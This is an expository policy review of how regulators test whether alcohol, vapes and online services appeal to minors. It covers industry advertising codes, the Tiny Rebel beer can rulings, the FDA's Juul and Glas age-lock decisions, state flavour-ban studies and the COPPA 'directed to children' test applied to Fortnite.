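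Television advertising followed the same pattern over a longer period. According to Noel and colleagues, a study by Ross and colleagues counted 131.5 billion impressions of alcohol advertisements on young people from 2005 to 2012. Only 15.2 billion came from advertisements that broke the industry's standard, so perfect compliance would have left about 88% of the exposure.

On average, the companies do better than the cap requires. In magazines, minors made up 11.8% of the 2011 audience, below their 15% share of the population aged 12 and over, though some of those data covered only readers aged 18 and over. The problem is therefore the titles and programmes that teenagers favour. Outsiders can't tell which brands advertise in them, because the FTC cannot legally publish figures for individual companies.

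Brands' own websites and social media pages instead ask visitors for a date of birth or use the age they gave when they registered. The FTC thought these sites and pages might have had as many as 50 billion further impressions in the same half-year. One company reported that the age page on a popular site turned away about 38% of visitors. The FTC acknowledged that the method fails when people lie, but it still opposed outside age checks just to view advertisements, because adults would have to give up more personal data.

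### What independent researchers found

Noel and colleagues reviewed 96 publications on alcohol marketing. Of the 19 studies that tested advertisements against a specific code, 15 concluded that self-regulation was ineffective, and none concluded that it was effective.

The size of the problem is less clear than that verdict suggests. Five of the studies started with advertisements that researchers already suspected, and found violations in all of them. Among studies that took random samples or every advertisement, violation rates ran from 12.3% to 86% on television and from 0% to 52% in magazines. Two American magazine studies found rates of only about 2% and 4%. The raters also had to interpret vague rules, and young people are more likely than adults to find a violation, according to Boniface et al. (2021). A board made up only of adults will therefore tend to miss some of what attracts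 teenagers.

The complaint systems look worse. *Does industry self-regulation protect young people from exposure to alcohol marketing?* (Noel and Babor, 2016) describes a European project in which panels of young people identified advertisements that appealed to them, and campaigners then complained about those advertisements to the national boards. The boards upheld only five of 47 complaints about youth appeal. Complainants did better in Denmark, where the alcohol policy network submitted 59 complaints between 2000 and 2005, more than half of them about marketing to young people, and won 37.

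In the United States, the Beer Institute received 14 complaints from watchdog groups and the public between 2006 and 2014, and its board found one violation. DISCUS upheld complaints more often. The Marin Institute, which campaigns against the industry, examined DISCUS's decisions from 2004 to 2007 and found that complaints from industry members were 12.7 times more likely to succeed than complaints from outsiders. Companies with a representative on the board also fared better. Bias would explain this, but competitors may also have prepared their complaints better. Noel and Babor found no case in which breaking a code led to any penalty beyond withdrawal of the advertisement.

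### A cartoon bear on a beer can

In the UK, the alcohol industry sponsors the Portman Group, which runs a code on the naming, packaging and promotion of drinks. Its Independent Complaints Panel considers whether a product has a "particular appeal" to under-18s. The panel has no legal powers, but if a producer refuses to change a product, the group can send retailers a bulletin asking them not to stock it.

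Tiny Rebel, a Welsh brewery, sold a red ale called Cwtch in a 330ml can with a cartoon bear and graffiti lettering. A member of the public complained that it looked like "a can of fizzy pop", according to the Morning Advertiser's *Complaint over Tiny Rebel can design upheld* (2017). The brewery replied that it did not aim its marketing at any particular group and that the can made clear it contained alcohol. The panel upheld the complaint in December 2017. The British Guild of Beer Writers reports that the panel objected to the combination of the prominent bear, the graffiti and the swirling primary colours. The panel also thought that placing the bear beside the words "Tiny Rebel" indirectly encouraged people to drink too much.

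The brewery disagreed, but the threat to its retail sales was enough to make it move its logo to the back of the can. The change followed five months of discussion and cost about £30,000. The brewery's managing director, Bradley Cummings, told customers it had to comply because the group had it "over a barrel commercially", The Grocer reported.

Two years later the panel upheld a second complaint, about the redesigned can. The Morning Advertiser's *Tiny Rebel can complaint upheld again* (2019) reports that the complainant thought it resembled a fizzy energy drink. The can had a teddy bear on the front, a bubble font and bright primary colours. The panel would have found the bear more acceptable on the back or side, according to The Drinks Business. A brewery spokesperson replied that the ruling rested on the opinions of ten people, not facts. Cummings told Good Beer Hunting (2019) that he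 would not change the can.

The brewery had a point about the evidence. The press accounts mention no survey of whether under-18s liked the can, and nobody showed that they were buying the beer. But the panel didn't have to prove intent, which had taken up much of California's case against Reynolds. When the panel ruled on eight of the brewery's products in 2021, its chair, Nicola Williams, accepted that the brewery had not intended to appeal to under-18s, according to the British Guild of Beer Writers. The brewery had already voluntarily dropped four of the eight.

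### Australia's code and its rival

Australia's Alcohol Beverages Advertising Code (ABAC) also covers product names and packaging. A federal health agency reviewed the scheme in 2012. According to *Analysis of Alcohol Industry Submissions against Marketing Regulation*, the agency was concerned that the scheme was voluntary, judged the content of advertisements but not their placement, and could not penalise breaches. Broadcasters could also show alcohol advertisements during live sport at hours when the rules would normally forbid them.

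In 2004 and 2005, researchers tested the Australian complaint system by submitting complaints about 14 advertisements that an expert panel had judged to break the code. The advertising board upheld none of them. In a similar exercise in the 1980s, with 16 advertisements chosen by members of the public, one complaint succeeded.

Health organisations responded by setting up their own Alcohol Advertising Review Board, which judges complaints without industry influence, according to InSight+'s *How to regulate alcohol marketing*. In 2012 and 2013 it fully or partly upheld 136 of 200 complaints, by Noel and Babor's count. The industry's panel had upheld 42 of the 157 it reviewed from 2010 to 2012. The true difference in strictness may be smaller, because the two boards judged different complaints and the health groups wanted to expose weaknesses in the official scheme.

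### When governments acted on the drinks

The Beer Institute's board found one violation in those nine years, an internet advertisement for an alcoholic energy drink called Sparks. Government agencies went further and acted against the ingredients of such drinks. In 2010 the FTC, the Food and Drug Administration and the Treasury's alcohol bureau coordinated warnings to four makers of caffeinated malt drinks, and the companies removed the caffeine.

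The best-known of these drinks, Four Loko, stayed on sale without caffeine. It was still 12% alcohol, so a 23.5-ounce can held as much alcohol as four or five ordinary beers. In 2013 the FTC issued an order against its maker, Phusion Projects, over how it had marketed the product. The agencies could remove the caffeine within weeks because they had safety grounds, but dealing with the rest of the product took more than two years.

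Taxes have had a more mixed effect. Australia raised its tax on ready-mixed spirits by 70% in 2008 because ministers thought the sweet drinks were attracting teenagers. Sales of the mixes fell, while sales of bottled spirits rose by a smaller amount. After Germany introduced a special tax on spirit-based mixes in 2004, adolescents drank fewer of them but more of other spirits. The same kind of substitution followed the ban on flavoured cigarettes. It may be worse with alcohol, since a teenager who mixes vodka at home can pour a stronger drink than the taxed one.

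### The industry's case for policing itself

The FTC has supported self-regulation mainly because, according to its 2014 report, self-regulation saves public money, moves faster than a government investigation, and avoids a conflict with the First Amendment, which protects advertising as speech. DISCUS says its code is stricter than anything the government could lawfully impose. Mary Jane Saunders, the Beer Institute's counsel, argues in *The Ad Code* (2026) that the institute's code adapts as media change. The Beer Institute (2026) extended the code in January to non-alcoholic drinks that carry beer brands.

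The claim that self-regulation is faster is partly right. DISCUS aims to consider complaints against members within a week, and a newer procedure gives an advertiser three business days to fix a problem informally. Both are far quicker than the case against Reynolds. But people can complain only after an advertisement appears, and a short campaign may end before the board rules. Canada's voluntary system checked advertisements before publication. In 1998 it reviewed 5,200, approving 44% unchanged, requiring changes to another 44% and rejecting 12%. Under a system that waits for complaints, the 56% that were changed or rejected would presumably have run in their original form.

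Self-regulation costs the government little, largely because few people monitor it. *Legal and regulatory instruments for NCD prevention* (2024), a review of policies on chronic disease in wealthy countries, covers evaluations of 27 self-regulatory schemes, nine of them for alcohol. Only seven had any enforcement, which was either minimal or not carried out in practice.

*Global Standards in Action* (2025), published by IARD, which alcohol producers fund, reports 98.2% full compliance with IARD's principles for digital marketing. By contrast, *Effectiveness of Regulatory Policies on Online/Digital/Internet-Mediated Alcohol Marketing* (2023) describes a small study by Noel and Babor in which 82% of alcohol brands' Facebook advertisements broke at least one guideline. Both figures can be right, because IARD's principles mainly concern keeping marketing away from minors, whereas many of the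 Facebook violations concerned content such as irresponsible drinking.

Critics of the codes have a strong case on exposure and enforcement, but nobody has shown whether the codes change how much minors drink. *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of population-level policies to reduce alcohol use*, a review of earlier reviews, found two that had considered this. One had found no evidence either way. The other concluded from a single study that self-regulation did not prevent marketing that can affect young people, but its evidence did not support that conclusion.

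The industry's best argument for self-regulation is the First Amendment, since a court might well strike down a law that copied the DISCUS code. That is a reason for companies to agree to the limits voluntarily, but not for their own trade associations to judge breaches. Cigarette companies, for example, agreed to limits in 1998 that state courts could enforce.

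## Vapes: approval before sale and limits on flavours

A vape, or e-cigarette, heats a liquid that usually contains nicotine into a vapour that the user inhales. In the United States, a vape maker must get permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a product, and its application must address use by minors, whereas an alcohol company can launch a drink and wait to see whether anyone complains about its packaging. Minors here are people under 21, because Congress raised the age for buying tobacco and vapes in December 2019.

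### What a maker has to prove

The 2009 law that banned flavoured cigarettes also barred companies from selling new tobacco products without authorisation. The FDA may grant it only if selling the product is "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The agency has to consider the whole population, which means estimating how many tobacco users would quit because of the product and how many other people would start.

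The main trade-off in regulating vapes is between the benefit to adult smokers who switch completely and the harm to minors who take up nicotine but would never have smoked. Vaping is less harmful than smoking. In a 2020 survey of 137 tobacco experts, half estimated that vaping reduces healthy life expectancy by no more than a quarter as much as smoking does.

Flavour affects minors and adult smokers differently. *Nicotine and tobacco product use among US middle and high school students* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63.6% of US students who vaped in 2025 used fruit flavours and only 8.5% used tobacco flavour. The FDA has therefore asked makers of fruit and sweet vapes for extra evidence that these flavours help more adults to switch from cigarettes than tobacco flavour does. If a mango vape helps only as many smokers to switch as a tobacco-flavoured one, its only additional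 effect is to attract more minors.

This is a youth-appeal test, but unlike the alcohol codes, it requires the maker to produce the evidence before the first sale. A large enough benefit to adults can also outweigh the appeal to minors. The Portman Group's panel did not have to consider any such benefit when it judged Tiny Rebel's bear.

For years the test had little effect. The FDA extended its authority to vapes in August 2016 but let products already on sale stay on the market while their makers prepared applications. Juul became popular during this grace period, which ended in September 2020 after a court imposed a deadline.

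### Juul

Pax Labs launched the Juul e-cigarette in June 2015. It looked like a USB stick and used nicotine salts, which make a strong dose less harsh to inhale. The launch campaign, "Vaporized", showed young-looking models against bright backgrounds. The company also gave out free samples at parties and promoted the device on Instagram. It said Juul was for adult smokers and put an age gate on its website. In a 2020 lawsuit, the Massachusetts attorney general alleged that the company had also bought advertising on children's websites, including Nick Jr.'s and Cartoon Network's.

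Vaping among high school students rose from 11.7% in 2017 to 20.8% in 2018 and 27.5% in 2019, according to *Comprehensive E-cigarette Flavor Bans and Tobacco Use among Youth and Adults* (Saffer, Ozdogan and colleagues, 2024). The Surgeon General, the government's chief public health spokesman, called student vaping an epidemic. By 2019 more than half of the high school students who vaped named Juul as their usual brand.

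Under pressure from the FDA, Juul withdrew its mango, fruit, creme and cucumber pods from shops in November 2018 and from its website in October 2019 (Cotti, Courtemanche and colleagues, 2024, *The Effect of E-Cigarette Flavor Bans on Tobacco Use*). Mint stayed on sale until November 2019, so for a year teenagers who had liked mango could switch to mint at the same shop.

Juul settled with 33 states and Puerto Rico in September 2022 for $438.5 million. The Connecticut attorney general, who helped to lead the investigation, said that the company had relied on age checks it knew to be ineffective. In April 2023 it agreed to pay another $462 million to New York, California, four other states and the District of Columbia. The 2022 marketing terms read like a list of what had gone wrong since 2015:

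- no cartoons, paid influencers, free samples or branded merchandise;
- nobody under 35 in any advertisement;
- no advertising on billboards or public transport, and none in media where less than 85% of the audience is adult;
- no flavours that the FDA has not authorised;
- age verification on the website's landing page and for every sale.

The 85% floor is equivalent to the 15% cap on young readers that Reynolds accepted in 2004, and much stricter than the alcohol industry's 26.2% cap. But the terms bound only one company, and most of its young customers had left before the settlements, so the settlements can't have caused most of the decline. By early 2020, only 25.4% of high school vapers named Juul as their usual brand, according to *Characteristics of e-Cigarette Use Behaviors Among US Youth, 2020*. In 2025, 9.1% of student vapers used it at all.

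### Juice boxes, toys and phones

In May 2018 the FDA and the FTC sent warning letters to 13 companies over nicotine liquids in packages that imitated children's food. A product called One Mad Hit Juice Box looked like a carton of apple juice. Others resembled Warheads sweets, vanilla wafers and a can of whipped cream, and one seller shipped its liquid with a lollipop. By August the agencies had warned 17 companies, and all of them had stopped selling the products.

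The letters worked quickly, but the agencies didn't have to show that the products appealed to teenagers. They argued that a small child might mistake the liquid for juice, drink it and be poisoned by the nicotine, so they had to show only that the package looked like food.

Later letters concerned the devices themselves. In 2020 the FDA objected to vapes that resembled smartwatches, fidget spinners and portable video games. In November 2022 it warned five firms about products that looked like glow sticks, Game Boys and walkie-talkies, or carried cartoon characters, and in October 2024 it targeted vapes that imitated smartphones and game consoles. In 2026 the FDA's *National Youth Tobacco Survey* announcement mentioned recent letters to retailers over products resembling candy, breath strips and cough drops.

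By this time the FDA no longer had to argue that a device looked childish, because none of the devices had authorisation and every sale was therefore illegal. Unauthorised vapes have stayed on sale, however. In 2025, 61.1% of student vapers used Geek Bar, a Chinese brand that the FDA had not authorised.

### The policy that left out disposables

At the start of 2020 nearly every vape on the American market lacked authorisation, and the FDA couldn't pursue them all at once. It announced that from 6 February it would prioritise enforcement against vapes with prefilled cartridges or pods, the type Juul had made popular, in flavours other than tobacco and menthol. *Characteristics associated with device type used* explains that the FDA left out disposable vapes because few minors used them.

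The National Youth Tobacco Survey, a federal survey of students aged roughly 11 to 18, counts students as vaping if they did so at least once in the past 30 days. Among high school students who vaped, the share mainly using disposables rose from 2.4% in 2019 to 26.5% in 2020, according to *E-Cigarette Use Among Middle and High School Students* (Park-Lee, Ren and colleagues, 2021). *Disposable e-cigarette use and associated factors* puts the share above half among all student vapers in 2021 and 2022.

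| Year | High school students who vaped | Student vapers who mainly used disposables |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 27.5% | 2.4% (high school only) |
| 2020 | 19.6% | 26.5% (high school only) |
| 2021 | 11.3% | 53.7% |
| 2022 | 14.1% | 55.3% |
| 2023 | 10.0% | 60.7% |
| 2024 | 7.8% | 55.8% |
| 2025 | 7.1% | 66.7% |

Multiplying the two columns gives the share of all high school students who mainly used disposables. In 2019 this was about 0.7%, while about 27% vaped something else. In 2020 the figures were roughly 5% and 14%. In 2025 they were about 5% and 2%, if high school vapers chose disposables as often as student vapers in general. So almost all of the decline in teenage vaping since 2020 was in pods and refillable devices, while the share mainly using disposables stayed at about 5%.

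The policy can't account for all of the early shift. Students filled in the 2020 survey between mid-January and mid-March, so some answered before the policy took effect. Juul had already withdrawn its sweet flavours, which gave students who wanted mango a reason to try other products. The overall fall may also have other causes, including the new age limit of 21, school closures, and a 2019 outbreak of lung injuries that frightened many vapers. Investigators later linked the outbreak to contaminated cannabis liquids.

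The survey's estimate of how many students vape is also uncertain, because only 29.7% of the sampled students took part in 2025. *Urban-Rural and Demographic Differences in Substance Use Among High School Students* reports that 16.0% of high school students vaped in another federal survey that year, more than twice the 7.1% in the table. The two surveys use different samples and questions, so the trend within one survey is safer to use than the level in either.

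### Why promises about marketing did not count

When the FDA began rejecting flavoured vapes in large numbers in 2021, it reasoned that flavour, rather than the type of device, attracted minors, because they had moved to disposables as soon as the older devices lost their flavours. A maker therefore could not justify a sweet product by pointing out that few teenagers used that type of device.

Two makers of flavoured liquids, Triton Distribution and Vapetasia, took the FDA to court after it rejected their applications without reading their plans to keep marketing away from minors. Triton's products had names such as "Suicide Bunny Mother's Milk and Cookies". The FDA had earlier told applicants that such marketing plans would be important. It said it skipped them to save time, because no plan it had reviewed until then would have reduced a product's appeal to young people enough to offset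 the appeal of a flavour. It also knew of no sales restriction that had done enough to keep minors from getting vapes, which many got from friends rather than shops.

The full Fifth Circuit appeals court sided with the companies and accused the FDA of changing the rules after they had applied. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (Triton's legal name), the Supreme Court unanimously set that ruling aside in April 2025. It held that the agency's demand for strong evidence on flavours was consistent with its earlier guidance. It did not approve the decision to leave the plans unread, and told the appeals court to reconsider whether that mistake could have changed the result.

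The FDA's reasoning applies well beyond vapes. A marketing promise limits where the maker advertises, but it doesn't change the product a 16-year-old gets hold of. With its campaign withdrawn, Juul would have passed most marketing rules by 2018, but it still sold mango pods. A device that a 16-year-old couldn't use might have offset the appeal of the flavour.

### A lock on the device

In May 2026 the FDA authorised four flavoured vape pods from Glas, a small Los Angeles company. Two are menthol, and the other two, mango and blueberry, are the first flavours other than tobacco and menthol that the agency has allowed. According to the FDA, the buyer must verify their age and identity with a government document and pair the device with a phone over Bluetooth. The vape stops working if it is separated from the phone, and the app makes random biometric checks that the registered adult is still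 using it. In the company's tests, most people aged 21 and over could set it up, while younger people could not.

The lock changed what Glas had to prove. ABC News' *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes a six-page FDA memo on the decision. Smokers who tried the vapes were much more likely to switch completely over three months, but the mango and blueberry versions showed no statistically significant advantage over a tobacco-flavoured one. Under the earlier approach, the FDA would probably have rejected the application for that reason. According to the memo, however, the products "did not have to demonstrate added adult benefit", because minors were unlikely to use them.

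That is sound in principle, because a flavour's appeal to minors does no harm if they can't inhale it, and adults keep a choice that a flavour ban would remove. But the evidence is thin. The memo does not give the number of smokers in the company's study, whereas the FDA's 2025 document on Juul's menthol pods ran to more than 90 pages and drew on research with 50,000 people. A set-up test shows that a teenager can't register the device alone, but not how often a 22-year-old will register one for a younger brother, which depends on how frequent the biometric checks are. The FDA has ordered Glas to measure and report how well the lock works, and can withdraw the authorisation if use among minors rises notably.

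Politics may also have influenced the decision. The FDA had first rejected the 2021 application, and when its scientists approved several flavours in February 2026, a senior official blocked them. Fortune (2026) reports that President Trump has changed his position on flavoured vapes, though a White House spokesman told the magazine that only science had guided the agency. Ten Democratic senators called the decision "shortsighted and reckless". The American College of Cardiology's *FDA Update* (2026) said it threatened progress on young people's use of flavoured vapes.

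On 28 August, the FDA authorised a second vape with an age lock, Juul2, but the lock was not the reason. An app for people aged 21 and over can lock the device, and using it is optional. Clearing the Air's *FDA authorises JUUL2 as second vape with age-gating technology* (2026) reports the evidence the FDA relied on: after six weeks, between 28.4% and 49.3% of people using the menthol pod had stopped smoking entirely, compared with 19.9% to 34.6% for the tobacco pod. The agency applied its ordinary test and decided that this benefit outweighed the risk to minors.

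Lawyers at the National Law Review read the Glas orders as a sign that other flavours can be approved in the same way. Even a perfect lock will do little about teenage vaping for now, because a student who wants blueberry can buy an illegal disposable that has no lock. But a lock lets a regulator permit a product for adults while acknowledging that it also attracts minors. Glas's check continues for as long as the person uses the product, whereas a visitor to Juul's old website passed the age gate only once. A chatbot service could do the same as Glas more cheaply, since its users are already online, but it would have to collect similar data about them.

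### What state and city flavour limits did

Between late 2019 and mid-2020, Massachusetts, New Jersey, New York, Rhode Island, Utah and Maryland adopted lasting limits on the sale of flavoured vapes. California followed at the end of 2022, and hundreds of cities and counties have their own limits. Researchers can therefore compare places with different rules, a natural experiment they lacked for Joe Camel.

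Most of these studies use difference-in-differences. If vaping falls by five percentage points in states with a limit and by three points in states without one, the estimated effect of the limit is the two-point difference. This assumes that vaping would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the limit. In these studies, a "rise" in smoking usually means that smoking fell more slowly than expected.

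*Flavored E-Cigarette Sales Restrictions and Young Adult Tobacco Use* (Friedman, Pesko and Whitacre, 2024) analyses a telephone survey of 376,963 people aged 18 to 29. *State E-Cigarette Flavor Restrictions and Tobacco Product Use in Youths and Adults* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares the six states with the rest year by year. *State-Level Flavored E-Cigarette Bans and Initiation Rates Among Youths and Adults* (Lin, Abdelfattah and colleagues, 2026) follows people who had never vaped to see who started. The table gives changes in percentage points, relative to places without limits.

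| Study | Ages | Vaping | Smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotti and colleagues | High school | −1.2 to −2.5 (frequent or daily) | Some rise, less clear |
| Cheng and colleagues, 2023 | High school | −2.7, not significant | +0.6, not significant |
| Lin and colleagues | 12–17 | No significant change in starting | Not studied |
| Cotti and colleagues | 18–20 | −3 to −5 | +2.4 to +2.6 |
| Lin and colleagues | 18–24 | −6.1 (starting) | Not studied |
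| Cheng and colleagues, 2023 | 18–24 | −6.0, just short of significance | +3.2 |
| Friedman and colleagues | 18–29 | −3.6 (daily) | +2.2 (daily) |

Saffer and colleagues combined four national surveys and reached a similar conclusion. In the version published in 2025, they report that young adults' vaping fell by two to three percentage points while their smoking rose, and that the limits had no effect on people aged 25 and over. Their results for adolescents are unreliable because smoking trends in the two groups of states had diverged before the limits began.

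Flavour limits have a clearer effect on people aged 18 to 24 than on those aged 14 to 17, although the case for them rests on protecting the younger group. One reason is how vaping is measured. Cotti and colleagues found no significant change in the share of high school students who had vaped at all in the past month, but the share who vaped often fell by at least 30% relative to its earlier level. Flavour limits may not stop teenagers from vaping occasionally, but they make a daily supply harder to keep up.

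Enforcement differs too. Massachusetts first banned the sale of all vapes for a few months, and many of its towns already had flavour rules. Cheng and colleagues estimate that vaping among 18- to 24-year-olds there was 12.8 points lower in 2023 than it would otherwise have been, a much larger reduction than any average across the six states. Utah exempted mint and menthol flavours, as well as adult-only tobacco shops. According to Saffer and colleagues, young people made about 60% of their vape purchases in specialist shops. They also describe an online survey of 1,624 adult vapers in Washington, New Jersey and New York, in which 45% of users could still buy banned flavours from shops in their own state.

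The results from California changed the longer the rules were in place. An early study of students in the north of the state found no fall in vaping a year after local limits began, and Friedman's earlier study of San Francisco found more teenage smoking. SDSU (2026), the news service of San Diego State University, reports that a much larger 2026 analysis of more than 2.8 million students found that vaping fell over time in cities with limits, with no sign of more smoking. According to *Local flavor bans followed by big drops in youth e-cig use* (2026), the analysis compared middle and high school students over six years of surveys from 2017. The researchers told UC San Diego that support for enforcement had grown over the years, and that California's low smoking rates and strict tobacco rules might make the results hard to repeat elsewhere.

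#### Did the limits push young people to cigarettes?

The smoking result matters most, because cigarettes are more harmful than vapes. In Friedman and colleagues' main estimates, there were about three extra daily smokers for every five fewer daily vapers, and more than four with other survey weights. If vaping does 37% of the harm of smoking, the average of the expert estimates, five fewer vapers would offset the harm of only about 1.9 extra smokers, so the limits would have done more harm than good in this age group.

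Cheng and colleagues found that among high school students the extra smoking was mostly in those who vaped or had vaped, as would be expected if they were replacing vapes with cigarettes. Cotti and colleagues found the clearest rise at ages 18 to 20, who are minors under the current tobacco rules. Two of Cotti's co-authors were supported by a grant from Global Action to End Smoking, which took money from the cigarette maker Philip Morris International until 2023. Global Action had no role in the analysis, and Friedman and colleagues reached a similar result from the same telephone survey.

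A weakness unrelated to funding is that the states that limited flavours had much lower rates of young adult smoking to begin with. In Cheng and colleagues' data, smoking at ages 18 to 24 fell from 6.7% to 3.8% between 2019 and 2023 in those states, and from 12.1% to 6.3% in the others. The fall in the other states was twice as large in percentage points, and the method counts the difference of about three points as smoking caused by the limits. But the proportional falls were close, at 43% and 48%. If the states with limits had matched the 48% fall, their rate would have been about 3.5%, only 0.3 points lower than it was.

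Cheng and colleagues also suggest that smoking in these states may have been close to the lowest level it was likely to reach. Friedman and colleagues tested this by dropping the ten states with the highest smoking rates, and the rise remained. Some substitution towards cigarettes therefore probably happened among young adults, but its estimated size depends heavily on how one expects smoking to decline. The evidence is weaker still for high school students. Cheng and colleagues found 1.8 points of extra smoking in 2021, but by 2023 the estimate was small and not significant.

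Maryland's flavour limit may reduce vaping among young adults without increasing smoking. It covers disposables and cartridges but exempts menthol and the refillable devices that adults tend to prefer. Friedman and colleagues found that both vaping and smoking fell there among people aged 18 to 29. However, Cheng and colleagues found more smoking than expected among Marylanders under 25, so the exemptions are promising, but the one result supporting them is disputed.

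Makers also adapted. Sales of vapes and cigarettes fell after California's statewide ban, but the CDC Foundation's *New Study Shows E-Cigarette and Cigarette Sales in California Have Declined* also reports a sharp rise in products labelled "non-menthol" or "clear". These contained chemicals that feel cool in the throat without tasting of mint. California extended its law to cover them from January 2025. When a rule names a flavour, makers can get around it by selling a product with the same effect under another name.

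### The UK's ban on disposables

The UK does not require vapes to be approved before sale. A maker only has to notify the medicines regulator, and the law caps nicotine at 20 milligrams per millilitre, well under half the strength of the Glas pods. After brightly coloured disposables became popular with British teenagers, the government banned the sale of single-use vapes across the UK from 1 June 2025. Ministers cited waste from discarded batteries and vaping by children.

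When the ban took effect, Elf Bar and Lost Mary, two of the biggest disposable brands, already sold rechargeable versions with replaceable pods, in similar colours and flavours and at similar prices. Young vapers in England had started moving to such devices before then. The first visible result was therefore a switch from one type of device to another. That may reduce the number of batteries thrown away, but it gives a 15-year-old little reason to stop vaping, since the ban did not restrict sweet flavours or bright packaging.

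The Tobacco and Vapes Bill, which the government introduced in November 2024, gives ministers power to restrict vape flavours, packaging and shop displays, and bans vape advertising and sponsorship. It also makes it illegal ever to sell tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009. Unlike California's first law, the bill gives ministers enough power over flavours to respond when a maker changes a recipe. They still have to choose which flavours to restrict, and the American studies suggest that they should watch cigarette sales to young adults as they do so.

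## How regulators decide that a product appeals to minors

Regulators have four main ways to decide whether a product appeals to minors. They can examine the maker's intent, the age mix of the audience, the content of the design, or whether minors are likely to use the product. R.J. Reynolds lost a case in California because it knew how many minors its advertisements reached. Tiny Rebel had to redesign a beer can because a panel thought the bear on it would attract under-18s, regardless of what the brewery knew or intended.

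| Test | Example of the wording | Evidence | Who carries the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | No action to "target Youth" (1998 cigarette settlement) | Company memos, marketing plans, data the company held | The regulator |
| Audience | At least 73.8% aged 21 or over (US spirits code) | Audience surveys, account records | The advertiser, before it places the advertisement |
| Content | No "particular appeal" to under-18s (UK alcohol code) | The design itself | A panel decides, without needing data from either side |
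| Foreseeable use | "Likely to be accessed by children" (UK Children's Code) | All of the above, plus complaints, research and use of similar services | The service |

Intent is hard to prove because few companies state in writing that they want 14-year-old users, and a company that avoids collecting users' ages has little evidence to hand over. California succeeded against Reynolds because the court inferred intent from the company's own readership data.

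An audience limit requires reliable data on users' ages. If every 15-year-old on a service claims to be 21, the company's records will show only adults. A percentage cap, like those in the alcohol codes, also lets a large service reach many minors.

A regulator can apply a content test before anyone has used a product, but careful reviewers may disagree about whether the same cartoon appeals to minors. Under a foreseeable-use test, evidence of actual use can settle that disagreement, but the test also covers products that minors use for reasons unrelated to the design, such as a chatbot that a teacher assigned.

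### "Directed to children" in US privacy law

The main American test for online products comes from the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which Congress passed in 1998. The law requires commercial websites, apps and games to notify parents and get their verifiable consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. It applies to services "directed to children" and to any other service whose operator actually knows it is collecting information from a child. It does not cover an app whose only minor users are 15, however strongly the app attracts them.

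The current wording, in eCFR's *§ 312.2 Definitions*, combines three of the four tests. To decide whether a service is directed to children, the FTC considers:

- its content, including subject matter, visual style, animated characters, "child-oriented activities and incentives", music, language, the age of models, and celebrities who appeal to children;
- whether advertising that promotes the service or appears on it is directed to children;
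- "competent and reliable empirical evidence" about who uses it;
- evidence of the intended audience, such as marketing plans and what the company tells consumers or business partners.

The FTC weighs the evidence as a whole, and no set number of factors is enough to decide the question. In 2025 it added user reviews and the ages of users on similar services to its examples of evidence. According to the FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), companies objected that they controlled neither, and that a competitor could post false reviews. The agency kept both but accepted that they might deserve little weight in a particular case.

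Cartoon characters alone do not establish that a product appeals to minors. In 2019 Google and YouTube paid $170 million to settle allegations that they had collected data from viewers of child-directed channels without parents' consent. FTC staff then told channel owners that bright colours or animated characters did not automatically bring a video under COPPA, and that a video was not directed to children simply because some children might see it. Inside Privacy's *Federal Trade Commission Updates, Streamlines COPPA FAQs* quotes later guidance that "some animated characters are directed to a general audience".

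A company's statement that its service is for adults or a general audience doesn't settle the question either. According to the law firm ZwillGen, under FTC guidance a site can be child-directed even if its terms of service prohibit children from using it. The statement can still help the company, because what it tells consumers is evidence of its intended audience. But the FTC can weigh that against the cartoon on the home page or what the same company told a toy maker. Ratings by app stores and other third parties may also carry little weight. The FTC noted in 2025 that platforms develop them for purposes that don't fully match COPPA's.

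Under COPPA, a "mixed audience" service is one that meets the criteria for child-directed services but does not have children as its primary audience. Its operator may ask each visitor's age before collecting other data, and then needs parental consent only for those who say they are under 13. The question must be neutral, with no preset adult age and no hint that encourages a child to lie. COPPA therefore accepts self-declared ages for these services, although a 12-year-old can enter a false date of birth.

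The FTC also considered exempting any service that analysed its users and found that no more than a set percentage were likely to be under 13. One supporter, an organisation that runs an FTC-approved compliance programme, argued that companies would then investigate their audiences without fear of creating evidence against themselves. Most commenters on the idea opposed it, saying that companies could manipulate the figures, that audiences change over time, and that checking everyone's age would mean collecting more data. The FTC dropped the exemption in 2025, partly because a single percentage would fit badly with a test that weighs many factors, and partly because small firms would find the analysis harder to afford.

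The supporter had identified a real problem, however. Under the current rule, a company that measures its audience may produce the best evidence against itself, but if it never does so, it can say it did not know that its audience included minors.

### Fortnite

Epic Games launched Fortnite, an online shooting game with cartoon graphics, in July 2017. In December 2022 the Justice Department sued Epic on the FTC's behalf for collecting children's data without parental consent. The department's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2022) used every part of the COPPA test.

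In the game's content, the government pointed to the colourful animation, the lack of blood, and the fort building, which Epic itself had compared to making dens from blankets and couch cushions. Players arrive in a flying blue school bus. A case based on these features alone would have been open to dispute, since adults play cartoonish games too.

The evidence of intent was much stronger. Epic employees discussing themes for the game had agreed that everything should generally be relevant to "a 8-14 y.o., as a litmus test", and one wrote, "We are NOT adult". Epic also licensed the brand to toy and costume makers and approved each product, its packaging, and its marketing plans. From 2018 to 2020, children's sizes made up more than half of the Fortnite costumes that the chain Spirit Halloween sold, with sales in the hundreds of thousands. Advertisements for Fortnite Nerf guns ran in media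 aimed at boys aged 6 to 11. By the first half of 2020, Fortnite merchandise had sold for more than $1 billion, mostly toys.

As evidence of Fortnite's audience, the government cited a 2019 survey in which 53% of US children aged 10 to 12 played the game every week, compared with 33% of those aged 13 to 17 and 19% of those aged 18 to 24. These figures give the share of each age group that plays, but an audience cap uses the share of players who are children. If there were equal numbers of people at each year of age, children aged 10 to 12 made up about 35% of weekly players between 10 and 24. Their share of all players would be different, because this calculation leaves out younger children and older adults.

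Epic avoided recording players' exact ages until September 2019, when it began asking US players for their birthdates. But it did ask players about their living situation and occupation. About 70% lived with parents or guardians, and about 80% of those were students, so roughly 56% of all players were students living at home. That group could include 17-year-olds and college students as well as 12-year-olds, so the figure is little evidence of how many players were under 13, the age group COPPA protects. Epic had better evidence from the 2019 survey, because the researchers had given it an early copy and a private briefing.

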